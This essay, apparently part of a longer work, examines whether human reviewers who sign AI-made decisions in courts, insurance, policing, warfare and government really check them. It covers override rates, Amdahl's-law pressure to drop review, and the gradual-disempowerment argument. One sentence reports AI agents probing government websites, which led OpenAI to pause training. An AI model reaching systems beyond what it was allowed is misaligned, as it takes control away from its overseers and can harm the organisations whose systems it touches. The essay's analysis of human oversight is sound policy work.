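Bernstein and colleagues measured how disagreeing with an AI system affects whether people hold a radiologist liable. They told 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. If the AI had also missed the bleed, 50.0% held the radiologist liable. If the AI had found it, 72.9% did. These figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, a company that sells radiology software.

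These figures allow a rough estimate of the incentive. Suppose a reviewer wants only to avoid blame. Let *q* be her estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong, *A* the chance of blame if she agrees with it and both are wrong, and *D* the chance of blame if she overrules it and it was right. Agreeing carries a risk of q × A, and overruling carries a risk of (1 − q) × D. Overruling is safer only if

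q > D ÷ (A + D).

A reviewer who wanted only to be right would overrule the machine whenever *q* was above 50%. The last column applies the formula to the jurors' answers.

| Case | Liable if AI missed it too (*A*) | Liable if AI found it (*D*) | Doubt needed to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% | 59% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% | 55% |
| Brain bleed, with AI's error rates disclosed | about 33% | 48.8% | 59% |

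The incentive to agree with the machine is fairly weak. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the machine is wrong should overrule it even if she only wants to protect herself. But a reviewer with twenty seconds per file will rarely be that sure.

The last row concerns jurors who learned how often the AI made the relevant kind of mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that this reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to one-third when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. Blame also fell by about a third when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI, so disclosure left the radiologist's incentive to agree with it almost unchanged.

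The calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake are discovered, which is true of a radiologist's missed bleed but not of everything Ms Hall does. The man may complain if she signs a wrongful refusal, but if she overrules a correct one, he gets money he isn't entitled to and has a reason not to report it. Her incentive to agree with the system then depends on whether auditors look for wrongful awards and whether her managers count how often she overrules it. These jurors also answered alone after reading a short case, without the expert witnesses and arguments of a trial.

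A second experiment suggests that radiologists are blamed less for disagreeing with an AI if they first read the scan without it. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, mock jurors considered a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Some jurors were told that he had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that he had looked at it twice, first without the AI and then with it. Nearly 75% of the first group thought he had failed in his duty, compared with 53% of the second.

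That is close to the 50% who blamed the radiologist in the earlier experiment when the AI also missed the bleed. A reviewer who records her own opinion first may therefore face little extra blame for disagreeing with the machine, though comparing separate experiments is risky. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes more time but should lower liability when the radiologist misses something. Deciding first also reduces over-reliance on the machine.

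Jurors gave the radiologist credit for the second reading in this vignette even though it didn't help the patient. They knew that he had looked twice but not how carefully. A department could exploit this by giving Ms Hall five seconds to click "fit" or "unfit" before it shows her the score. A tribunal would need to know which documents she had opened, and for how long, to tell whether she had formed her own opinion.

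## What officials who signed machine decisions did in practice

Some organisations record how long staff spend on each decision, or at least how often staff overrule the machine. Auditors and journalists have obtained a few of these records.

### How often officials disagreed

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a scoring system that Polish job centres began using in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups. A clerk recorded eight facts at registration, such as age, gender and disability, and then interviewed the person at a computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each answer to a list, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. The system used 24 data points to assign each person a profile, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% of people fell into the third profile, for those with serious difficulties such as chronic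 disease or addiction, and in practice the job centres offered them little.

Clerks could accept or refuse the profile. Early statistics indicate that they refused just under one in a hundred, mainly because they had no time to consider individual decisions, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Practice differed a good deal between offices. In many, clerks left the decision to the computer. In others, the profile was one part of a broader assessment, and some staff adjusted the result to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk could have done that without refusing any profile, by choosing a different answer from the list during the interview, and the statistics would then have recorded an acceptance.

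Police in Spain overrule their software more often. VioGén scores each case on 35 factors (Euronews, 2024) to estimate how likely a violent partner is to attack again, and helps produce a security plan for the victim. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, reports that officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it, but accept it about 95% of the time. About 8% of the women rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14% of those rated at low risk. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the system had assessed. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

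The 55 cases are disturbing, but they don't show that officers should have raised those scores. If most of the women police assess are in the two lowest groups, many of the deaths will come from those groups even when the software ranks the women correctly. It would help to know how often officers raised a low score, and whether the women they singled out were in more danger than the rest.

Accounts differ on how staff use RisCanvi, an algorithm that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Eticas Foundation's *e-Riscanvi* says that a team from several professions usually adjusts the algorithm's result. It also reports that, after a 16-month trial with 675 prisoners, the authorities said the reliability of predictions had risen from 67% with clinical judgment alone to 75% with the algorithm's support. *El Estado algorítmico*, a study of RisCanvi and VioGén based on legal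 sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, concludes that human oversight is ineffective in practice. A count of the scores that teams raised and lowered would be better evidence than either account.

Very different offices can have the same override rate, so even a precise count leaves much unknown. Suppose clerks decide 10,000 cases and overrule the system in 100 of them, roughly the Polish rate. The table shows three invented offices with this record.

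| Office | Wrong profiles before review | Errors repaired | Correct profiles spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, perfect clerks | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, clerks who catch only glaring errors | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Poor system, clerks who overrule at random | 2,000 | 20 | 80 | 2,060 |

Review removes every error in the first office, but the third office would do better without its clerks. Review helps only when clerks correct more wrong decisions than they spoil right ones. An override rate can't show whether that is happening, because it gives only the total of the two.

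The 1% rate does, however, limit how many errors the clerks could have corrected. If an independent audit found that the system got 20% of decisions wrong, clerks who changed only 1% would have left at least nineteen in twenty errors uncorrected. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. This is strong evidence against the system, but it doesn't provide an error rate, so the clerks' 1% remains ambiguous.

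### Seconds per signature

Very short review times are harder to defend, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which the company considered the treatment necessary. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the refusal. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty refusals took ten seconds.

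Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna needed doctors' signatures. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 signatures took about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or the work of about 94 doctors over the two months if each works 1,600 hours a year. The former executive who developed the system told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. Before the system, Cigna paid many small claims because reviewing them cost more than they were worth.

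Cigna Healthcare (2023) disputes much of this. It says the software is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, and only matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It also says that the review happens after treatment, that most claims reviewed are paid automatically, and that refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

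The case that ProPublica followed required some medical judgment. Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second company doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. If matching codes really does settle a claim, though, a doctor may have nothing useful to add, and the law could let the software refuse such claims openly.

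Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a denial, so the doctors who signed would rarely learn of a mistake. They did get monthly feedback on their speed, in a spreadsheet that counted the cases each had cleared.

Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the journalist Yuval Abraham on Lavender, an Israeli intelligence system that marked people as targets. His sources said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. According to Fortune (2024), the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and its list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point. The sources said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate. They are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims.

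If the figures are right, about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 were not militants, and reviewing every name for 20 seconds took about 206 hours. Checking that a target was a man would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male civilian, so the reviewer had almost no chance of correcting that error whether she spent 20 seconds or an hour on the check.

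The IDF, Israel's army, rejects this account. It says the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and that it uses no AI to identify militants. Its directives require analysts to examine every target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

The army's reply is mostly about the rules, while Abraham's sources described what they did. Both accounts of the review could be true if officers ignored the rules, but they also disagree about what the system was for. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later repeated the 20-second figure, but that figure came from the magazine's own interviews with intelligence officers, so the article does not independently confirm it. Approval logs that recorded what each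 officer opened could settle much of the dispute.

The United States has published more about the output of its targeting platform, Maven Smart System, than about how people review that output. US forces used Maven to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, according to a Washington Post report carried in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this ten times what was possible before the platform. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that CSIS also estimated that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

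By April the total had passed 12,000, the journalist Katrina Manson said in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview about her book on the programme. She noted that this was not necessarily the result of AI. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 possible targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Only some of these become strikes.

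CSIS describes an exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If 20 people each worked a twelve-hour shift on 1,000 targets, each target could get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 5,000 targets, each could get less than three. A real campaign might divide the work among many more people, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the time to check each target shrinks as the number of targets rises.

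Manson describes an army targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea of why the machine had flagged each target. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. But a commander who assumes the targeter has checked a target may be relying on a check that never happened, which makes her approval a weaker safeguard than it appears.

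CSIS is more optimistic, arguing that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Its best evidence is that the system brings scattered information together. The programme's founding director recalled that his staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Software that does the collecting could leave far more time for judgment, but only if commanders don't use the time saved on more targets. The output figures suggest that they used at least some of it that way.

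The targets on the first day included a school in a former military building, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor. That alone doesn't show whether the software, an outdated record or a commander's judgment was at fault. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven, declined to comment on the system's performance in the war.

### Screeners who noticed the wrong scores

Officials do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes in ordinary work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about child abuse and neglect decide which reports to investigate. A tool shows them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and found that staff were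 less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score they had seen was wrong.

These screeners had several advantages over Cigna's doctors. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account. They could also check the family's records themselves if, for example, a score seemed too low for a family with a long history of neglect. They decided one report at a time, and their office expected them to disagree with the score sometimes. They needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the highest scores, which made disagreement harder but also gave it a regular procedure.

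The study can't separate these advantages, so it doesn't show which of them a benefits office should copy first. The error it tested was also unusually easy to catch, because the fault corrupted the tool's data but not the screeners' own information. If years of biased reporting had distorted the records, the screeners and the tool would have relied on the same flawed information. A "wrong" score here is one the tool miscalculated, regardless of what later happened to the child.

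Polish clerks also had independent information, since the unemployed person was sitting in front of them, but they lacked the time to use it and had little protection if they did. Better information probably helps only when an official can act on it.

### Who answered afterwards

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. The doctors' signatures had made them easy to identify, and ProPublica named several, but the defendants are two Cigna companies. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because its doctors used the software. In March 2025 a federal judge rejected this argument, holding that the health plan's wording did not mean that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

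This is a clear rejection of ceremonial sign-off, though the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, not whether the patients were right. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026 and that the lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The patients are still waiting for a trial, which is set for 30 November 2027.

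Poland changed its system sooner, though the clerks had little to do with it. The country's human rights commissioner took the profiling rules to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. The unemployed had no right to challenge a profile or demand human intervention, so the clerk's formal power to reject a profile was of little use to them. Courts, auditors and campaigners took about five years to end the profiling, which review of individual cases had not done.

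Australia's Robodebt scheme involved fewer signatures, because the government had removed most of the human checking. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme spread people's annual income from tax records evenly across the year to estimate what they had earned each fortnight while on benefits. A person who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could therefore appear to have earned money while unemployed. The government demanded repayment and left people to prove that they didn't owe it. The government gave up this method in 2019 after legal challenges, and later refunded or cancelled the debts.

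A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible when the scheme began and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denied. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of departments, had breached their code of conduct. It could not punish those who had already left. Senior people were eventually held responsible even without a signature on each debt, but only after an inquiry had reconstructed what they knew, years after the scheme had ended.

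In Britain a chief constable, Craig Guildford, lost his post much faster. His force, West Midlands Police, had supported banning fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. The force cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Guildford told a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI, then admitted in January 2026 that the invented match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

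Guildford answered for the error because he led the force and had defended its evidence, although he had not typed the question himself. His mistaken assurance to parliament harmed him as much as the invented match did, and the force also faced criticism for how it had gathered the rest of its evidence. His departure is therefore weak evidence of what usually happens to a senior official after an AI error alone. It does show how exposed a signatory is if nobody has told him which parts of a document a machine wrote.

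Two American federal judges kept their posts after a similar failure. In July 2025 Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. They later told Senator Charles Grassley that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had drafted the orders with AI tools, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Neals introduced a written policy on AI. Wingate required a second clerk to check every draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cited.

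A judge's authority gave both orders legal effect, and both judges answered for them in public. But it was the lawyers in the cases who had noticed the errors, because they could look up the citations and had a strong reason to. Wingate's remedy makes sense because a printed case lets a reader check the draft against something the machine did not write, much as the family records did for the screeners in Allegheny County.

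### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI virtual minister. It had begun as an assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them from corruption. A decree makes him responsible for Diella's creation and functioning.

The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. A minister must ordinarily be a person who can take an oath, answer questions in parliament and lose office for bad decisions, and a program cannot meaningfully do any of these. The decree meets part of the objection by giving parliament a human to question. Rama's position resembles that of Belgian ministers, who countersign for a king who cannot be blamed. But they sign one act at a time, while Rama has accepted responsibility for everything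 the system does.

Diella's title shows very little about who decides. Rama announced a gradual transfer, and the appointment itself awarded no contracts. If officials continue to evaluate the bids and Diella only presents the result, its role is ceremonial and the Albanian government works much as before. If the software ranks the bids and nobody can realistically reject its choice, the officials who complete the paperwork have the ceremonial role. The decree names only the prime minister, so a company that loses a tender would still need to find out which of these happened and whether anyone with the authority to refuse the award had read its bid.

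## Competitive pressure to remove the human signature

When an office buys an AI system to save time, its officials' review soon takes up most of the time that is left. Suppose the system assesses a benefits claim in one minute and an official then reviews the file for 20. If a supplier offered a version that was ten times faster, each claim would take 20.1 minutes instead of 21, a saving of under 5%. If the office kept the old version and dropped the review, each claim would take one minute, making the process 21 times faster.

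| Arrangement | Average minutes per claim | Speed compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute AI, 20-minute review of every file | 21 | 1 |
| AI ten times faster, same review | 20.1 | 1.04 |
| One-minute AI, 20-minute review of one file in twenty | 2 | 10.5 |
| One-minute AI, 20-second review of every file | 1.33 | 15.8 |
| One-minute AI, no review | 1 | 21 |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, so the case for removing the reviewer gets stronger. Removing Ms Hall from the faster version would make it 201 times as fast.

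The department can get most of the benefit without removing her signature. Cutting her review to twenty seconds saves 98% as much time as abolishing it, and ministers can still tell the public that an official approves every refusal. Pressure for speed is therefore more likely to make sign-off ceremonial than to end it openly, at least where the law or public opinion favours a signature.

The calculation leaves out some practical considerations. A department that mainly wants to decide more claims can hire more officials to work in parallel, so that review costs money but doesn't delay other claims. Twenty minutes also matters little to a claimant who has waited six weeks for a hospital to send his records.

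### Half a government in two years

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying the purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making". He said the government would assess its ministers, directors general and entities on their ability to adopt the change, their speed, their understanding of the technology and their mastery of AI tools.

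Those criteria probably put more pressure on a minister than any foreign rival does. If she keeps officials reviewing files for another year, her ministry looks slow, and the errors they catch would not count in her favor under any of the criteria.

In May the cabinet approved the programme's first group of services for citizens, residents and businesses and set up a team in each ministry, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). By September the cabinet also had an AI adviser, which worked much as the Ming secretaries did with their slips. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation, connect them to past cabinet decisions and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject.

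On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy. WAM (2026), the state news agency, lists its targets:

- Agentic AI should support 50% of government operations, services and procedures.
- Carrying out operations and developing strategies should take at least 50% less time.
- The quality and accuracy of the government's output should improve by 90%.
- The government should train 80,000 federal employees.
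- At least 90% of the agentic systems should run within secure government infrastructure.

Sheikh Mohammed said he wanted the government to be the fastest, most efficient and best prepared for future technologies. From March 2027, an agent called Mira is to let people ask for services in their own words.

A government can halve the time without removing reviewers. If a permit now takes an official an hour, a one-minute AI draft and a twenty-minute human review would cut the time by 65%. To halve it again, the government would have to shorten the review, because even an instant draft would save only one more minute.

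If the accuracy target means 90% fewer errors, meeting it could leave so few to correct that even a fairly careful reviewer would spoil more decisions than she repaired. That would be a good reason to remove her. But the ministry would first need someone independent to measure the errors, and a ministry in a hurry may prefer to rely on the system's own figures.

### Who approves what

UAE officials also say that people remain in charge. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that an August workshop for more than a hundred federal officials adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables". This could mean that an official approves each decision, or that a minister chose the software.

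At a panel in Dubai in October, the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said that officials had mapped all government services and found some tolerance for AI in about 70% of them. In the other 30%, he said, the risk of a mistake was too high for the government to consider AI at present. He also said that agents may not make decisions that affect a person's livelihood, which he called a red line. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) gives passport renewal as an example of a task he considers suitable for agents.

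Al Olama also described a "control tower" to which every federal AI agent must connect. It logs each agent's actions and reasoning steps, and people and other AI systems audit the agents continuously. He compared the agents' permissions to a bank's "maker and checker" system, in which one person prepares a transaction and another with enough authority approves it. He said in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible.

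These are real commitments. The red line would keep Ms Hall's refusals out of an agent's hands, but its boundary is unclear. The government's first agents work in areas including procurement and tax auditing, where a lost contract or a large tax demand can ruin a small business. If the agents only prepare papers for an official, they respect the red line. Neither newspaper's account of the panel specifies which decisions need a checker, or whether the checker must be human.

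The targets may also influence where officials draw the boundary. If the target and the mapping count services in the same way, converting half of all services would require converting about five in every seven that Al Olama considers tolerant of AI. Ministries put forward their own candidates for the next phase, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). A minister assessed on speed has a reason to treat a doubtful case as low-risk.

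Responsibility is clearer for the programme than for any single decision. A minister or head of entity leads each team, so a senior person could answer for how the ministry uses its agents. A citizen with a wrong tax bill would know which institution to complain to, but might not know whether any official had seen the bill.

The programme may be more modest than it sounded in April. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services. He thought trust, governance and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The November target is for operations that agentic AI "supports", and an office could meet it while its officials still made every decision.

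### Safety rules in thirty days

The people who write the rules can also face pressure for speed. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft federal regulations, which cover areas such as aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. ProPublica's report relied on department records and interviews with six staff members. One employee recalled the presenter at a December demonstration saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Another understood him to mean that staff would become proofreaders.

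According to notes of a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We want good enough." He said getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than twenty minutes, and he wanted a rule to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in thirty days.

Thirty days contain about 168 working hours, so a twenty-minute draft would take roughly 0.2% of them. People would spend the rest checking the evidence, reading the law and arguing about the text. A faster Gemini could save only minutes, so anyone who later wanted the rule in two weeks would have to cut the time people spend on this work. Justin Ubert, an official in the department's transit agency, told a conference that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down. He predicted that people would eventually only monitor exchanges between AI systems.

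The demonstration showed why proofreading is a poor substitute for drafting. Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would become law. Someone who writes rules would notice the omission at once, but a tired proofreader checking the words on the page might not. The department also had fewer people to check drafts, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than a hundred lawyers.

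The department may have exaggerated its plan somewhat. Zerzan called it the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two administration technology officials doubted this, and one described such claims as marketing. The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. There is also a good case for faster rule-making, since even a small change can take years. AI could sort comments and check citations while the rule-writers kept enough time to decide what the rule should be.

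### The gradual-disempowerment argument

The UAE and the Department of Transportation chose speed for themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments may eventually have little choice. Their paper also covers the economy and culture, but the part that concerns states runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments serve people partly because people vote and protest, and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
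2. As AI systems take over this work, a government can raise money, keep order and run its offices with fewer people.
3. Governments compete with one another. One that keeps a person in every decision is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so it must follow its rival or lose ground.
4. A government that needs people less has less reason to heed them.
5. People therefore lose influence a little at a time, and with it the means of getting it back.

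Each change can look sensible to the people who make it, so the argument doesn't require an AI system that seeks power or a politician who plans a coup. Kulveit and colleagues regard laws that require human oversight as mostly stopgaps, because they leave the competition in place.

Given the first premise, an official's signature might matter even when she rarely catches an error. Suppose a government wants to stop benefits in a town that voted against it. If hundreds of officials must sign the denials, some may refuse and others may tell a newspaper, so the government has to limit its orders to what they will accept. A program that issues the denials imposes no such limit, and neither do officials who sign them in batches without opening them.

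For the fourth step, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with *rentier states*, which live largely on income from resources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Political scientists have long argued that such governments are less accountable. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its voters firmly controlled the government before the money arrived. A country with strong courts and elections might likewise keep them after AI takes over much of its administration, but a country that automates before building them might never do so.

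### Whether governments compete on speed

The third step depends on an analogy with firms and armies. A firm with higher costs can go bankrupt, and an army that reacts too slowly can lose a war. But a country that takes three weeks longer to decide a pension claim doesn't disappear, and its neighbours gain nothing from the delay.

Slow administration could still weaken a country over time by holding up investment. If it lowered annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, the country would be about 3% poorer after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. Voters might accept that loss to keep human review, but losing a full percentage point a year would leave the country about a quarter poorer, which would be much harder to accept. Nobody has shown that reviewing individual decisions reduces growth by close to a percentage point, and most of the loss would probably come from a few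 kinds of decision, such as building permits.

The UAE has more reason than most countries to worry about speed because it competes for investors who can easily go elsewhere. WAM reports that it ranked ninth in the world for foreign direct investment inflows in 2025. Prestige matters too. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that other Gulf states would probably feel compelled to match the UAE's programme. If they do, the practice will have spread through imitation, without any of them losing ground economically.

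The argument fits military competition best. An enemy could not safely ignore the pace at which American forces struck targets with the Maven system. Al Olama warned that limits on AI, starting with autonomous weapons, put a country at a disadvantage if its adversary doesn't sign up to them. That warning makes much less sense for administrative work such as passport renewals.

A simple game shows the difference. Two rival governments each choose whether to keep or drop human review. The table uses invented numbers to show one government's benefit from each choice.

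| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| We keep review | 3 | 1 |
| We drop review | 4 | 2 |

A government gains one point by dropping review, whatever its rival does. But if both drop it, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had kept it. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and it describes an arms race fairly well. In a benefits office, the rival's choice hardly affects the government. If the government thinks the advantages of review outweigh its drawbacks, it gets 3 by keeping review whatever the rival does, so there is no dilemma.

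Even in an arms race, governments can end up keeping review if they face the same choice every year. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that only a few states lead in AI and that their leaders could probably cooperate. Suppose each government keeps review until it catches the other dropping it, and then drops it for good. With the numbers in the table, cooperation lasts if each government values next year's result at least half as much as this year's.

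But that assumes a government finds out within a year that its rival has cheated. If discovery takes five years, each government must value next year at least 87% as much as this one. Human review is unusually easy to fake, because a rival can keep every signature while cutting the time officers spend on review before signing. Verifying an agreement to keep humans in military decisions would require access to records of what officers opened and for how long, which armies will be reluctant to share.

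### Who loses power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether everyone would lose influence. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the people at the top of governments and AI companies should keep their power, and truthful AI advisers could warn them before they lost it. On this view, the more likely danger is that a small group ends up with nearly all the power. The notes add that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

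*Also very rough response*, a reply in defence of the paper, argues that formal power need not remain real power, pointing to how much Britain does in the name of the King. It also predicts that an institution's AI systems will serve the institution's interests rather than those of the person nominally in charge, who may already serve the institution more than they control it.

The reply describes a real possibility, but the King is a doubtful example of humans in general losing power, since his power went to other humans whom voters could remove. The critic and the defenders also disagree mostly about presidents and chief executives. If the critic is right, a president's signature would still mean something, but Ms Hall's might not, and the man with the spinal injury would be no better off.

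Another objection is that people resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history is full of conflict over new technology. He uses the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

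This is a fair criticism of any prediction that officials will inevitably disappear from government. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how often resistance succeeds, and his own list of social mechanisms includes *lock-in*, where early choices become too hard to reverse. For example, a department that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot quickly restore their review in response to a protest.

### Law, lawsuits and voters

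Legal duties are the most direct obstacle to removing the signature, but records from the insurer Cigna suggest that a law can preserve the signature without ensuring a real review. Europe's main duty of human oversight, which will not apply before December 2027, could also allow signatures without real review. Oversight laws also don't remove competitive pressure from rivals in countries that have no such laws.

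Lawsuits can challenge the review itself, because US federal rules must rest on reasoned decision-making. Experts told ProPublica that leaving too much to AI could breach this requirement. Transport companies and safety groups have the money and the motive to read a new rule closely, so a carelessly drafted rule is more likely to end up in court than a wrong benefits decision.

The threat of defeat in court may still be too weak to change an agency's behaviour. Suppose fast drafting saves eleven months on each rule and a defeat adds two years. An agency that cared only about average time would still prefer fast drafting unless it raised the risk of defeat by more than 46 percentage points. That calculation leaves out the harm a bad rule does to people, and the officials who ordered the faster drafting may have left before the judgment. Individual claimants have even less influence through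 the courts, where cases such as the one against Cigna take years.

Voters can force a change more broadly, but they don't all want the same thing. In surveys, people usually prefer some human involvement, though accuracy and a working appeals system seem to matter more to them, and they also dislike waiting. A minister who halves the queue for benefits may gain votes even if her officials have stopped reading the files, because voters notice the shorter queue but not most of the errors. Voters are most likely to react after a scandal on the scale of Robodebt, when many people have already suffered. In the UAE, voters cannot remove the cabinet.

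Some of the strongest calls to slow down in 2026 came from AI companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside the companies and coordination on the pace of progress. The same month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Such pauses may give governments time to prepare for more capable systems, but they don't protect a human reviewer from the systems governments already have. When a system produces an assessment in one minute, the reviewer is already the bottleneck.

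The calls had no obvious effect on the UAE's plans. In October, when asked about the pace of AI, Al Olama said "that train has left the station", and the cabinet approved its strategy six weeks later. But he wanted governments to agree on a firm deadline for global rules, starting with rules on weapons that can decide to kill.

### Accountability without a reviewer

Banks feel competitive pressure more directly than ministries do, and they have strict regulators. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three meetings with banks and insurers about what was holding back their use of AI. According to its summary (Bank of England, 2026), the firms' risk departments were cautious and might be delaying new systems. The firms disagreed about whether that caution was right. Some said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that risk management should focus more on testing, monitoring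 and limits on what a system may do.

Members of the Bank of England's advisory group also thought that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as firms adopted agents, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (Bank of England, 2026). *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives of the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important.

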